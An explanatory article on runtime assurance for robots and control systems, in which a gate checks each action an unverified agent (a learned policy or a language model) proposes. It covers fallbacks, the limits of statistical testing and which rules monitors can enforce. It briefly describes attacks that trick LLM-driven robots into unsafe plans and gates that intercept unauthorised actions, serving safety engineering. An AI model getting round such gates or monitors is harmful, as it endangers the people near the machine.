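# Safety assurance for autonomous agents behind a runtime gate in robotics and control systems

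## What is a gated autonomous system, and what does assuring it mean?

A gated autonomous system is a machine in which the component that chooses actions does not directly control the motors, brakes or valves. A separate mechanism, the gate, checks each proposed action and admits, corrects or refuses it before anything moves. Engineers use this arrangement when they want the abilities of a component they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network trained by trial and error or a language model that plans a robot's tasks, in a place where a single wrong movement can injure or kill someone. Runtime assurance is the wider practice of monitoring a system and intervening while it operates, instead of relying only on proof or testing beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists nine other names for it, including sandboxing, conflict resolution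 and emergency braking, and notes that people in many fields have reinvented the idea independently.

### The four parts

The agent is the part of the system that proposes actions, and nobody has verified it to the standard the job demands. It may be a learned policy (a function from sensor readings to actions, fitted by training), a planning program, a language model or a person. Medical engineers have long had to treat people as unverified components. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. No one can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

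The gate receives the machine's current state and the proposed action, and outputs the action the machine will perform. Hobbs and colleagues divide it into a monitor, which checks for approaching violations of the safety limits, and a decision logic, which selects the command sent to the actuators (the motors, brakes and other devices that produce movement). A gate that changes an unsafe action as little as possible, instead of replacing it, is called a safety filter, although some authors use that name for every gate.

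When the gate blocks an action, the fallback takes over. Engineers assure the fallback separately and tend to keep it simple. For instance, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, whatever caused the dive.

The last part is the physical machine, which control engineers call the plant. It limits what every other part can do. For example, no software can make a vehicle brake harder than its tyres and brakes allow.

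The agent must have no path to the actuators except through the gate, a requirement we can call the no-bypass rule. If a spare network connection or a maintenance command ever lets the agent drive the motors directly, even a good gate provides no protection while that happens.

### One action, from proposal to execution

In a simple example, a warehouse robot carries goods down an aisle where a person is standing ahead of it. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². The agent is a learned policy whose training rewarded fast deliveries, and the fallback is full braking until the robot stands still. We first assume that the person does not move, the robot travels in a straight line, its sensors report distance and speed exactly, and the brakes act instantly. None of these assumptions holds in a real warehouse, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from relaxing them.

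The robot's computer runs a control cycle many times a second. In each cycle, the sensors supply the state, which here is the robot's speed and its distance from the person. The agent then proposes an action, such as accelerating further. The gate uses a model of how the robot moves to compute the state that action would lead to by the end of the cycle, and checks whether full braking from there would still stop the robot short of the person. If so, the gate passes the action to the motors unaltered. If not, it discards the action and the motors receive the fallback's braking command instead.

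Hobbs and colleagues give this procedure as a short algorithm. Write x for the current state, a for the proposed action, b(x) for the fallback's action, F for the model that predicts the next state, and S for the set of states from which the fallback keeps the machine safe for ever. Then:

executed action = a, if F(x, a) lies in S; otherwise b(x).

A robot that starts in S stays in S under this rule, because every admitted action and every fallback action leaves it in S. The rule does not depend on how the agent arrived at its proposal.

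The gate has to check whether the machine can stay safe from the next state onward. Suppose a robot is half a metre from the person, moving towards them at 3 m/s, and needs more than two metres to stop. It has not touched anyone, so it is still in the constraint set, the states in which no safety constraint is violated. But a collision is already certain, so the robot is outside the safe set, the states from which some available control keeps the machine within the constraint set forever. A gate that waited for contact or near contact would intervene too late to help.

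The choice of fallback can also go wrong. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot-arm system whose gate widens each forbidden zone by 8 centimetres. When the monitored point of the arm enters a widened zone, the gate replaces the whole proposed command, including the gripper's, with zeros. The design also calls for retries, alternative skills and a safe abort, but the released software contains none of these, so the zero command is the only fallback. Whether it is adequate depends on what quantities the command sets. If a warehouse robot takes accelerations as its input, a zero command would keep it rolling at its present speed into the person.

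### What assurance means

Hobbs and colleagues define a system as safe if it stays out of every condition that could, in the worst-case environment, lead to death, injury, serious damage or another unacceptable loss. They distinguish safety from reliability, which is consistent performance over time. A robot that breaks down every morning and stands harmlessly in its charging dock is safe but unreliable. A gate protects safety, but it may well make the machine less reliable at its job.

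In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) divide a machine's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and the hazardous states in between. A hazard is a condition that causes a wrong transition between states and may lead to a mishap. Examples include a software fault that commands acceleration at the wrong moment and a patch of oil under the warehouse robot's wheels.

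A hard constraint, such as "never strike the person", must hold at every moment, however much performance a violation would gain. A soft constraint penalises violations or limits them on average, so any particular violation remains possible. An example is a training reward that subtracts points for each collision. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make a related distinction between robust guarantees, which cover every disturbance within stated bounds, and probabilistic ones, which permit failure with some small probability. Under a probabilistic guarantee, a catastrophe can happen even when every modelling assumption is true. They find that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, provided failures are rare enough, but troubling for a self-driving car, because the most dangerous events tend to be unusual ones that barely affect averages.

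Four further terms describe the work of showing that a system is safe, and people often confuse them. Hobbs and colleagues' definitions apply to the warehouse robot as follows.

| Term | Definition | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Determining whether the system meets its requirements | Proving that the gate's code admits only actions after which the robot can still stop in time |
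| Validation | Determining whether the system meets the needs of its users | Finding out that hard braking throws the load onto the person, which no requirement mentioned |
| Assurance | Justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended with limited vulnerability to uncertainty, hazards and threats | Having good grounds to let the robot drive among people |
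| Certification | Determining whether the system conforms to set criteria for a class of similar systems | Checking the robot against the standard for mobile robots |

A system can pass one of these and fail another. Even if a gate's proof is correct for braking at 2 m/s², the gate offers little protection on a floor where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². Engineers catch that mistake through model validation, which compares the model with the real machine.

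Assurance is usually written up as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers call that environment the operational design domain, or operating domain: the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and the people present, that designers built the system to handle. Hsu and colleagues use this idea to argue that a safety guarantee only states the conditions under which a particular system will not fail in a specified way, in answer to the common complaint that guarantees promise an impossible absolute safety. Their argument seems right, but it shifts much of the responsibility to whoever must make sure those conditions hold where the system is used, such as on a warehouse floor.

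### From interlocks to language models

The simplest ancestors of the gate are industrial interlocks, which prevent two states from occurring together. An elevator's interlock keeps the doors shut while the car moves and the car still while the doors are open. Circuit breakers and anti-lock brakes, which Sha and colleagues cite as everyday safety devices, act when a system leaves its normal range. All of these devices work without information about the main controller's goal. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulation requires this kind of independence in nuclear plants, where safety systems must be completely separate from control systems, and similar regulation is common in other countries.

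The modern form of the idea grew out of factory managers' fear of updating their software. Sha and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute describe a research department that had improved a production process and demonstrated the gains on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down at a cost of thousands of dollars. The standard protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking the majority's output, did not help. If only a minority of the computers are upgraded, the others outvote the improvement, and if a majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

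The Simplex architecture lets a new, complex controller run a machine while the machine stays within safe limits, and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when it does not. To demonstrate the design, its developers balanced an upside-down pendulum by computer and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, inserting any bugs they liked. The developers reported that the audience could improve the control but never degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) works out the control theory and applies the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

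In 2001 Sha summarized the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", and later illustrated it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, alter or delete items, and then check that the result is in order, which is quick. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination sorts correctly whatever the fast component is, even a person. In physical control, often no one can tell whether a steering command is correct, but a gate can determine whether the state that follows the command is still recoverable. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the decades-old control laws of the 747, can handle.

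Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, made the gate more important, because an agent in training changes constantly and a safety argument about any one version is out of date almost immediately. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a gate called a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which appeared at a conference the following year. They compute the shield in advance from a formal safety requirement and a coarse model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the action the agent has chosen and corrects it only if it is unsafe. Like the warehouse gate, the shield has to plan ahead. In their example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge.

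Since 2025, the agent behind the gate has increasingly been a language model. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines a gate for such agents as a function that allows, blocks or substitutes each proposed action before it takes irreversible effect, and explicitly traces the idea to shields. Earlier systems such as AgentSpec had already shown that the mechanism works for software tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) assumes this and reports that, on one benchmark, blocking bad actions raised the task completion rate because those actions would have silently corrupted data the tasks depended on.

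The biggest change is where the safety rules come from. The warehouse gate compares a distance with a stopping distance, but a household robot with the instruction "do not harm humans" needs someone or something to work out what that means in a particular kitchen. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, in which a second language model, shielded from the user's messages, turns such rules into formal constraints for the robot's surroundings. A logical procedure then checks the proposed plan against them. The paper proves that the resulting plan satisfies these constraints whatever plan the agent proposed. Under attacks designed to trick the agent into dangerous behaviour, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. The proof does not guarantee a share of zero, because it covers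 only the constraints that the second model wrote down. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for its own layer between agent and robot, which intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions in simulation. Both systems are large improvements on having no gate, but neither enforces a hard constraint in the sense that the warehouse robot needs.

### The promise

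Since the factory upgrades of 1995, the design's appeal has been that the agent can change while the safety argument stays the same. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents this idea in its strongest form, arguing that the safety case should attach to the gate so that developers may retrain, update or replace the agent without repeating the argument. The warehouse operator would collect evidence about the sensors, brakes, gate and fallback once, and could then install a new driving policy every week. A bad policy would stall deliveries but would not injure anyone.

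It is unclear whether a gate can keep a real machine safe regardless of the agent behind it, and even supporters of the idea differ on how far to trust it. Wan and colleagues leave the agent out of the safety case entirely, and prove a theorem to justify this, provided that the gate, the fallback and the method of estimating the machine's state do not change. Hobbs and colleagues agree that engineers need not verify the gate again when the agent changes, but say that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, not to replace the need for some confidence in the agent itself. They also advise against a gate where a simple controller would do the job or where the agent can be exhaustively verified, because a gate adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

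Some of the newest designs weaken the separation between gate and agent on which the promise depends. *MetaAct* (2026) builds its gate from the agent's record of successes and failures, and tests the rules by replaying past runs. The gate can therefore include rules that no designer thought to write. But the evidence for the gate then comes partly from one agent's behaviour, and a replacement agent may fail in ways that the old record doesn't contain.

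## Why can testing the agent not settle the matter?

When failures are rare, testing an agent produces evidence about its safety very slowly. Instead of using a gate, the warehouse operator could let the learned policy drive under human supervision and count the accidents, but the policy would have to drive for a long time before the operator could trust it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, the highest λ that would have given this result at least a 5% chance is the solution of e^(−λn) = 0.05, which is ln 20 / n, or very nearly 3/n.

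If an agent runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim that the rate is below r per hour, a tester therefore needs about 3/r hours without a failure.

| Target (failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One machine running day and night | A thousand identical machines |
|---|---|---|---|
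| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row applies to commercial aviation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the rules there tolerate a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. The table is for tests with no failures. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and a second raises it to about 6.3.

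The rule's assumptions that runs are independent and conditions stay the same are both optimistic. A thousand robots in one warehouse share the same software, floor and lighting, so a wet floor could make dozens of them fail on the same morning, and a month on a dry floor provides much less evidence than a thousand independent robot-months. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the independence assumption by giving the system a separate probability of failing when its previous run failed. The assumption of unchanged conditions is a bigger problem for learned agents, because developers keep changing the agents.

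### The arguments of 1993 and 2016

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with ten thousand copies.

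Butler and Finelli then considered ways to avoid this arithmetic. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Another approach was to have several teams write the program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. The versions' small failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates.

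They found one exception. About 16 months of testing is enough if a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten inputs a second. But a flight controller or an agent driving a warehouse robot processes ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testers have no idle time to skip.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini put the point in Bayesian terms in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then observes n hours without a failure should assign a probability of n/(n + t) to the next t hours also being failure-free. When t = n, the probability is one half, so a year without failure justifies only even odds on a second such year, which is weak support for certifying an aircraft. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the reliability levels that can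 be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate was no higher, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

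### What the driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over those miles, it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 95% reduction works out to about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

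The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles but supports the same conclusion. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles and found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, and none of the eleven crash types became significantly more common.

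Independent researchers also found a lower crash rate. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash narrative and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than people. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The comparison covers about 50 million miles and 64 driverless crashes. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this gap by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. Its findings on intersection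 and single-vehicle crashes fit those of Kusano and colleagues, but its method cannot measure how often the cars crash.

This is strong evidence that one driverless service injures fewer people than the average driver in the same places, but much weaker evidence about deaths. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American fatality rate has stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so human drivers would be expected to cause three or four deaths over Waymo's distance. A count that small can vary a lot by chance, and the national rate includes rural roads and freeways that Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and does not report them separately.

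The record also combines the agent's performance with that of the rest of the service, including remote staff who help the car interpret unusual situations, and it pools every software release since driverless operation began. Waymo judges whether each release is "safe enough" beforehand, in a safety case, and treats the mileage as a later check. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 18 million hours, well under a hundredth of the three billion that the aviation target requires.

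### Why old evidence fades

The n in 3/n is the number of hours of operation for one system in one kind of environment. If the warehouse operator installs a new driving policy every week on a thousand robots, each version runs for at most 168,000 hours. Even with no failures, data from those hours alone can't establish that the version's failure rate is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The operator can reasonably add the weeks together if each version is at least as safe as the last. But retraining adjusts parameters throughout the network, which can improve its behavior in one situation and worsen it in another that no one thought to test. Even a small doubt matters when the target is strict. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the latest retraining introduced a fault that kills someone every million hours, the expected rate of deaths is at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the aviation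 figure, however many safe hours the previous version had.

A new place has a similar effect. Waymo's results in Atlanta are encouraging. Its June 2026 update reports 86% fewer injury crashes there over 5.4 million miles, despite different road layouts and traffic. But those miles provide little evidence about the most serious crashes, because an average human driver would have had only about 1.2 of them over that distance, and none about 30% of the time. Confidence about serious injuries in Atlanta therefore rests mostly on miles driven in other cities. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

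### Combining test hours with prior evidence

Before testing a machine, engineers already know something about it from design reviews, component tests and experience with earlier models. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor expresses the knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. But no assessor knows enough to justify the whole distribution, so part of it has to be assumed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion becomes highly sensitive to those assumptions.

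Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then searches all the priors that fit this belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

A simple case shows how it works. Let θ be the assessor's initial probability that the system has no dangerous faults whatsoever, and let p be the failure rate to rule out. The most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining probability just above p, because an unacceptable system with a rate that low is the likeliest to survive the test. After n hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

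θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

With θ = 0.5, reaching 95% confidence takes about 2.9/p hours, almost the same as under the rule of three. With θ = 0.9, it takes only 0.75/p hours. That would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 69 million, which fits the conclusion of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that strong prior confidence can make testing driverless cars feasible. But even with θ = 0.9, the aviation target still requires 750 million hours. An assessor who starts at θ = 0.1 needs 5.1/p hours, more than under the rule of three.

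So the method helps most where engineers already have good reasons for confidence. A learned agent is a poor candidate because it is hard to justify a 90% belief that a large neural network has no dangerous faults. Since AI systems do fail in operation, the 2019 paper extends the method from failure-free records to records with some failures.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two later developments that deal with changing systems. The first applies evidence from before a software change to the new version, assuming that the change was an improvement. For retrained agents, that assumption is often in dispute. The second, "confidence bootstrapping", ties the size of a deployment to what the evidence supports so far. A few vehicles run first, their safe operation supports a forecast over a limited future period,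 and the fleet grows as the forecast improves. The second seems more useful because it limits how many people are exposed while there is still little evidence.

### Modest targets, simulators and large fleets

Some machines don't have to meet the aviation figure. Butler and Finelli use "moderate reliability" for failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, and their objection concerns rates below that range. Industrial standards use integrity levels to set targets according to risk. A thousand warehouse robots could support a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour in about four months, but the policy would have to stay frozen throughout. People working nearby would also be at risk from robots whose safety was still unproven, unless supervisors stood ready to stop the robots.

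Simulation avoids that danger and is very good at exposing bad agents. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes and found roughly one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the module perfect information about surrounding vehicles and traffic lights, so sensor errors did not cause the crashes. It is harder to show that an agent is good, because if a simulator leaves out a rare event, such as a pedestrian hidden by glare from a wet road, even a billion simulated miles provide no evidence about how the agent would handle it.

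Some researchers try to reduce the miles needed by choosing test cases carefully. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes replacing billions of miles with 118 representative tests of 15 seconds each, or about half an hour of driving in total. A set of weights converts the passes and failures into an estimated accident rate. The estimate can only be as good as the weights and the choice of cases, and neither is easy to check for situations nobody has recorded. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but the software may also fail in ways that human drivers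 don't.

Large fleets are the best way to accumulate the miles needed for statistical evidence of safety, as Waymo's mileage shows. But most of that evidence arrives after deployment, so it cannot justify the initial decision to deploy.

### What a gate changes

One of the main reasons for building a gate is the amount of testing the agent would otherwise need. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) starts from the estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours. With a gate, engineers have to show that dangerous proposals don't get through, rather than measure how often the agent makes them. If the gate is a small program with a fixed rule, they can do much of this by proof, which needs no test hours and stays valid when the agent changes.

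The proof still depends on the assumed braking rate and on accurate sensors, and only measurement can support those assumptions. The rule of three applies to these measurements too, but the number of trials needed is often manageable. If engineers make 30,000 emergency stops, across the loads and floors the robot will meet, and none falls short of the assumed braking rate, they can claim that fewer than one stop in 10,000 will. At one stop a minute, this takes three weeks.

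The agent still affects how often stops fail in operation. If the gate has to order an emergency stop once every hundred hours, one failure in 10,000 stops means one failed stop per million hours. A new policy that forces a stop every minute would raise this to about one every 170 hours, with the same brakes and the same gate. A new policy might also drive down aisles the old one never used, where the lighting is worse and nobody has tested the sensors. Developers therefore still have reason to test each new agent, but they can look for things that show up in days, such as how often it triggers the gate and where it takes the robot.

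## Which safety requirements can a gate enforce?

A proof can replace test hours only for requirements written as rules the gate can check. A gate cannot check "The robot must not hurt anyone" because no instrument measures future injuries. To get a checkable rule, engineers name the accident they want to prevent, find the conditions that lead to it, state a constraint that excludes those conditions, and then write the constraint as an inequality or a logical formula. This works completely for some requirements, but others lose part of their meaning in the process, and a few have a form that no gate can enforce.

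### From an accident to an inequality

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works through these stages for "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test. A neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The gate between the network and the flight controls is meant to avoid collisions and keep the wingman inside the permitted airspace. A safety pilot on board the wingman can take over at any time.

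Their method, systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for accidents that arise from design errors, human decisions and interactions between working parts, as well as from broken components. The analysts start with a list of unacceptable losses, which for Have Leash runs from death or injury to a failed mission. They then list six hazards that could lead to these losses. The first is that the aircraft violates its minimum separation from other aircraft or terrain, and the matching safety constraint is that it shall keep that separation. Write E, N and U for an aircraft's position east, north and up, with subscripts W for the wingman and L for the lead, and ρ for the minimum distance. For the two aircraft, the constraint becomes

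√((E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²) − ρ ≥ 0.

A computer can evaluate this inequality from two position reports. The inequality describes only the constraint set, so the gate needs a stricter condition that also excludes states in which the aircraft are closing too fast to avoid each other.

In STPA, the analysts then consider whether each command in the system could be dangerous to give, to withhold, to give too early or too late, or to continue for the wrong length of time. One unsafe control action in Have Leash is that the gate's correction arrives too late to keep the aircraft apart. This could happen if the calculation overruns its time slot, so the analysts require the gate to finish within a portion of the slot. Even a flawless proof about distances would have missed this problem, because the inequality doesn't include computing time. The analysts also add a requirement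 about units, in case the gate sends a speed in feet per second to a device that uses knots.

The gate is responsible for only two of the six safety constraints, separation and airspace. A separate monitor and the safety pilot handle loss of control. Another constraint is that the aircraft "shall execute planned operations", which no gate can ensure by refusing actions.

The analysts also wrote soft constraints, such as staying out of the lead's jet wash, the disturbed air behind its engine. Crossing it quickly may be harmless, but lingering there can cause a loss of control. Training discourages the network from lingering, but the gate has no information about jet wash, so it could steer the wingman into the wash to prevent a collision. The analysts rely on the safety pilot to watch for that.

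### Violations that show in a finite history

The theory of what a gate can enforce comes from computer security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one, and proves that they can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose every violation can be recognized from a finite history of steps and cannot be undone by any later step.

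"Never exceed 0.5 m/s within two metres of a person" is a safety property, because the log of any run that breaks it contains a moment when the robot was too fast and too close. "Every order is eventually delivered" is a liveness property. No finite log can prove a violation, because the robot might still deliver any outstanding order later.

Schneider argues that a monitor has only the history of the current run, so it cannot base a decision on what the program will do later. To reject a run, it must do so after finitely many steps, so any rule it can enforce is a safety property. By the same argument, a monitor cannot enforce requirements that compare several possible runs. For instance, whether a hospital robot's route reveals a patient's diagnosis depends on which route the robot would have taken if the diagnosis had been different.

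When a monitor cannot check a rule, it can still enforce a stricter one, but this also forbids some harmless behaviour, or in the extreme case all behaviour. Monitors are also easy to combine, because a program running under two of them obeys both rules. Gates that steer are harder to combine. A collision gate and an airspace gate could command opposite turns, which may be why the Have Leash plan includes tests of both functions at once.

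Ray extends the theory to gates for agents whose actions cannot be undone. Such a gate is sound if the executed actions never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing when everything the agent proposes complies with the rule. Ray proves that a gate can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories are still acceptable.

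One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and refuses exactly those actions that would complete a violation. For the other half, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks it, although every finite beginning of that run could still continue into a compliant one. Suppose the agent proposes this run one action at a time. At each step the history, including the proposed action, matches the start of some compliant run, so a transparent gate has to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule.

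The construction assumes that refusing an action has no effect of its own. This is reasonable when the action is sending an email, but often false for a moving machine. The warehouse robot, for example, keeps rolling after a zero command. In robotics, then, enforcing a safety property also requires a fallback that works from every state the gate allows the machine to reach.

The memory condition matters for rules about totals. A gate can enforce a speed cap without memory, but to enforce a daily limit on morphine it needs a running total and a trustworthy clock. Richer rule languages are also harder to analyze. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can determine in general whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. Designers who want to check their rules automatically need a more restricted language, and the one Ray proposes still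 covers caps, quotas and revoked permissions.

### Open valves and deadlines

The rule "every opened valve is eventually closed" has the same form as Ray's example of an unenforceable rule, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." The gate has to allow or refuse the opening when the agent proposes it. If it refuses, it may be blocking an agent that would have closed the valve a minute later. If it allows the opening and the agent never closes the valve, the rule is broken, but the violation doesn't occur at any particular moment.

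A designer might instead have the gate block every command except "close" once the valve is open. The agent can comply with this rule and still leave the valve open by sending no commands. Schneider discusses an equivalent rule for a shop that may do nothing but deliver after taking a customer's money, which the shop can also follow by doing nothing.

Adding a deadline, such as "closed within ten seconds", turns the requirement into a safety property, because a violation can be detected once the ten seconds have passed. A monitor that can only refuse actions or stop the program still can't enforce it, since stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation occurs at a preventable event. For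 example, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because that rule is violated by a tick of the clock.

An engineer can get around this by letting the gate close the valve itself. If the valve takes two seconds to shut, the gate must send the command within eight seconds of the opening. The guarantee then depends on the valve as well as the software, because if the valve jams open, the rule is broken whatever the gate commands.

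Even the speed cap needs this kind of care. The gate can't stop a person from walking up to a fast robot, so it has to slow the robot before the person gets too close. Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², and people walk towards it at no more than 1.6 m/s. Slowing to 0.5 m/s takes 0.75 seconds, during which the robot covers about 0.94 metres and the person 1.2. The gate must therefore start braking when the person is just over four metres away. With that margin, the gate can enforce the cap as long as nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s.

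### Rules that depend on meaning

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to the yes-or-no questions in its rules. For a rule about distance, this depends on sensor accuracy. A rule such as "Do not hand a child a knife" is harder to check because the gate has to recognise knives and children, and no known inequality defines either.

A robot's motion often doesn't show whether its task is safe. *HazardArena* (2026) reports trials on a real robot arm with matched safe and unsafe instructions, including hand-overs near a baby that share the same structure and differ only in whether they are acceptable. A policy trained only on safe tasks completed the hazardous ones in 39.6% of trials, compared with 46.0% for the safe ones. Training it to refuse cut hazardous completions to 0.4%. That is a large improvement in the agent, but a gate that checked only the arm's path could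 not have distinguished the two kinds of hand-over. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) gives the example of carrying a container of liquid near electronics, which can be dangerous even if the arm touches nothing.

In such cases the gate needs a classifier that gives each proposed action a danger score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. A miss is a dangerous action that the gate allows, and a false block is a safe action that it refuses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, which no other rule or combination of classifiers can beat. Designers can improve on that limit only by giving the gate better information, such as a second camera angle.

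Imagine a household robot that makes 10,000 hand-overs, of which 20 would be dangerous. Its designers can choose between three thresholds, with error rates invented for this example:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Dangerous hand-overs allowed | Safe hand-overs refused | Chance of allowing at least one dangerous hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 5% | 4 | 499 | 98% |
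| Medium | 5% | 20% | 1 | 1,996 | 63% |
| Strict | 1% | 60% | 0.2 | 5,988 | 18% |

The last column uses Ray's formula 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, where q is the share of dangerous actions (here 0.002), β is the miss rate and H is the number of actions. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Even the strict setting, which makes the robot nearly useless, leaves an 18% chance that someone dangerous gets a knife or something similar. To bring that chance below 1%, the miss rate would have to be under one in 2,000.

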